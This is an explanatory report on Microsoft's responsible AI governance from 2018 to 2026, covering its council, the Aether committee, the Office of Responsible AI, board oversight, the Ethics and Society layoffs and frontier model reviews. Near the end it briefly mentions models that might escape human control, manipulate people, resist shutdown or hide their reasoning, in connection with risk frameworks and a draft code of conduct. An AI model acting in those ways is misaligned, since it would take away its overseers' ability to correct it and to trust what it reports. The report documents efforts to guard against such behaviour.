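Microsoft describes the council's purpose in fairly general terms. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the council brought together "accountable leaders" and teams from research, engineering and policy to confront difficult questions. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a page for customers that still named Smith and Scott in March 2026, calls it a forum for grappling with "the biggest challenges surrounding AI" and making progress on policies and processes. Neither description mentions a council vote on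 individual products.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives more detail about the council, which meets every quarter and includes corporate vice presidents accountable for how their own groups follow Microsoft's AI rules. Each vice president has a Division Lead, who runs the day-to-day process, keeps the vice president informed and works with senior Responsible AI Champs. If a team building a hiring tool skipped its bias tests, for example, the problem should reach a vice president through this chain, and the vice president might have to explain it to Smith and Scott.

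Crampton wrote that Microsoft had modeled this system on how it already handled privacy, security and accessibility. This is close to what Shum promised in March 2019, although Crampton did not mention him.

### How leading a council differs from backing a committee

As Aether's executive sponsors, Shum and Smith backed a single advisory body. Smith and Scott, who chair the council, now oversee the whole program, which includes Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, the engineers who build testing tools and the vice presidents who release products. They can hear from both sides when Aether and a product group disagree, which makes them more like judges than advocates for Aether.

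Shum could advise Scott Guthrie's AI teams but did not manage them. The council helps Aether by bringing product group executives together with the people who oversee the rules and making them answerable for the result. It also depends less on one person's interest. If Kevin Scott left, the council would have an obvious vacancy, whereas Shum's departure left no title to fill.

The disadvantage is that Aether has to share its backers. A committee with its own sponsor can ask that person to take up a single worrying product, whereas the council must cover the entire program in four regular meetings a year. A launch a month away may not be able to wait for the next meeting, so Aether would still need a quicker way to reach senior executives, such as the route to the Senior Leadership Team that it used for difficult sales.

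Aether's place on the council has also become less clear. Crampton listed the committee among the participants in 2023. In 2025, Microsoft described the vice presidents as serving on the council and put Aether in a wider "Responsible AI community" with Microsoft Research and the red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. On its customer page, Microsoft also lists Aether under research and credits it with "thought leadership". Aether's experts may still attend council meetings, but Microsoft's later accounts of the membership do not confirm this.

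### Who Crampton reports to

Responsibility for the Office of Responsible AI has moved within Smith's part of the company. On June 29, 2021, Smith (2021) announced the biggest reorganization of Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs department in 20 years. Microsoft's responsible AI staff, presumably including Crampton's office, left Technology and Corporate Responsibility, which also worked on broadband access and university relations. They joined Privacy and Regulatory Affairs under Julie Brill, the chief privacy officer, along with the digital safety and accessibility compliance teams.

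Smith's reason was that he expected governments to regulate AI, along with privacy, cybersecurity and much else, and he wanted Microsoft to be able to comply on the day each law took effect. Brill's lawyers already did this kind of work for privacy. Smith also wrote that his department would deal with regulators and coordinate across the company, while engineering and other teams would "assume direct responsibility for huge amounts of work". The council's use of accountable vice presidents is consistent with that plan.

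The move suggests that Smith had come to see responsible AI partly as legal compliance. This probably made the Office more secure, since a company can cut back an ethics program more easily than one that keeps it within the law. The change helped Aether less, which dealt with questions that no rule covered yet.

Brill reported to Smith, so in 2021 there was at least one manager between Smith and the responsible AI staff. By May 2023, Crampton was writing that she reported to Smith. Microsoft may have removed the intermediate manager, or Crampton may have been speaking loosely and naming the head of her department rather than her direct manager.

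The evidence from 2025 is harder to interpret. The blog post *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) announced that year's report. Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president of the Trusted Technology Group, signed it first, followed by Crampton. In Smith's 2021 reorganization, Hutson had taken over the group that the responsible AI staff were leaving. The joint signature could mean that the Office now belonged to Hutson's new group, but people can sign a blog post together without one managing the other. Crampton signed the foreword to the 2026 report alone.

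Nothing suggests that the Office ever reported to Scott. His influence over responsible AI comes from the council and from the engineers and researchers he manages. Crampton wrote in 2023 that Scott oversaw Microsoft Research, which supports the view that the researchers Aether relied on stayed in Scott's organization after Shum left.

### The board committee above the council

Microsoft's board of directors follows this work through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Accounts differ on how much the committee does. According to the customer page, it provides "oversight and guidance" on responsible AI policies and programs. According to the 2025 report, Microsoft regularly reported its progress to the committee and asked for guidance. A year later, Microsoft wrote that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the committee to update it on their progress, which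 could mean little more than briefing it.

The documents are also unclear about whether the Office answers to the board. Crampton's statement about reporting to Smith is better evidence of who manages the Office than a diagram in the 2025 report, which lists the board first, then executive leadership, then the Office of Responsible AI. A reader could take the diagram to mean that Crampton reports to the directors, but the text around it supports a looser arrangement, in which Microsoft tells the board about the program as a whole.

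The committee gives the program an audience that Smith and Scott do not control. If the two lost interest in the council, the directors could in principle notice that the reports had become thin. The directors also cover environmental and social policy, so they are much less likely to hear about one disputed product. Microsoft gives no example of the committee changing a decision about AI.

### The closure of Ethics and Society

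The end of the Ethics and Society team is the best available test of how far the council's backing went. The team, which was separate from both Aether and the Office, helped the people designing products apply Microsoft's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest.

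Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after that reorganization, in which a Microsoft vice president told the team that Scott and Nadella were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. This account is weaker evidence of what Scott and Nadella wanted than a statement from either of them would be. But it is more credible than a press release, because the vice president was explaining the changes to the people affected and did not know that outsiders would hear the explanation.

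Crampton's post responded to the attention the closure had drawn. Crampton wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use models such as GPT-4. It had also moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams to bring their expertise closer to the products. It then closed the rest of Ethics and Society, "which affected seven people". Crampton said the company's experience of which structures worked best had guided the decision.

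The two accounts agree fairly well on the facts and differ mainly in emphasis, because Crampton counted the people affected by the final step and Platformer compared the team with its size at its peak. Moving ethics specialists into design teams may well have been a good idea, since a designer is more likely to consult someone at the next desk than a separate team. But the specialists would have lost colleagues who could support them when they objected, and their new managers would have had products to ship.

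Crampton also said that nearly 350 people across the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. These figures are reasonable evidence that Microsoft had not fired its only AI ethics staff, but they are a weaker answer to Platformer's report. Crampton said that the total had grown since 2017 but gave no figure for 2022, so readers cannot tell whether the number of full-time staff had recently risen or fallen. Crampton did not address the claim about pressure from Scott and Nadella.

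That claim matters because Scott co-chaired the council. If the recording gives a fair picture, he was pressing for faster releases while he was supposed to make sure that Microsoft released AI responsibly. Some conflict is hard to avoid. Shum had also been responsible for AI products, but Scott's conflict was sharper because Microsoft was racing to sell a new and poorly understood technology. Smith, whose department did not build the models, was probably better placed to argue for delay, though there is no record of whether he did.

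It is also uncertain whether the council had any part in the closure. Crampton wrote only that "we made the hard decision", and without a founding date it isn't clear that the council existed in October 2022. Senior leaders' general support for responsible AI did not protect every team that worked on it. Aether survived, and its experts had studied GPT-4 before release, so the pressure for speed had not ended its work.

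### Who approves the most powerful models

Two other groups have had more direct authority over advanced models than the council has in Microsoft's descriptions. The first is the joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, whose review process dates from 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and the board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the product that used the model.

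The second group appears in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles models that might threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft first gives its most capable models difficult tests of general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, specialists look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards and another assessment. Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

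The results then go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, with a recommendation that must explain why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. These officers or their delegates make the final decision. The framework does not name Smith or Scott, and it mentions neither the council nor Aether, but the two men are the obvious candidates because they lead the council. As Chief Responsible AI Officer, Crampton must review changes to Microsoft's practices under the framework before they take effect.

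This leaves Aether without a guaranteed role in some of Microsoft's most serious AI decisions. The committee could still contribute, especially on the newer risks. In February 2026, Microsoft had not yet set risk levels for models that might escape human control or manipulate people on a large scale, and was still researching how to test for either. Aether has concentrated on such problems since 2019.

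### The position in 2026

Smith and Scott still led the council when Microsoft published its third annual transparency report around the start of September 2026. Microsoft said the council held quarterly oversight meetings and was made up of corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Division-level leaders supported them, and below those leaders the champions worked with product teams. This account of the structure does not mention Aether. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post announcing the report, mentions neither Aether nor the council.

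These omissions suggest that Microsoft no longer presents Aether as central to how it governs AI, the way Nadella did in 2018. They don't mean that Aether had closed, since Eric Horvitz was still its chair that month and a short blog post has no need to name every internal body. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) centers on a reworked Responsible AI Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop the new version, which separates the rules for models, platforms and applications.

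The number of reviews helps explain why rules have become so prominent. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, besides the more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases. The generative AI reviews alone average about 600 per quarterly council meeting, so Smith and Scott can't have considered more than a tiny fraction of them. Instead, employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the requirements that apply.

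The Sensitive Uses cases were also changing. Nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer, as the police request had in Aether's early years. More than 30% involved AI agents, software that operates a computer, or other systems able to act with some independence. The report gives the number of cases submitted, but to judge how strict the reviews were, an outsider would also need to know how many products Microsoft stopped or changed and how often an executive overruled the experts.

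On September 14, 2026, less than two weeks after the report, Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own MAI models, used *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) to open a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for those models. The draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

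The code addresses how a model should behave, while the Responsible AI Standard governs Microsoft's employees. Someone will have to decide whether a model has broken the code and what should happen if it has. The council would be a natural place to settle disputes between Microsoft AI and the rest of the company, and Aether has the expertise to study whether a model's stated reasoning can be trusted. It is unclear whether Microsoft intends to give either body that role.
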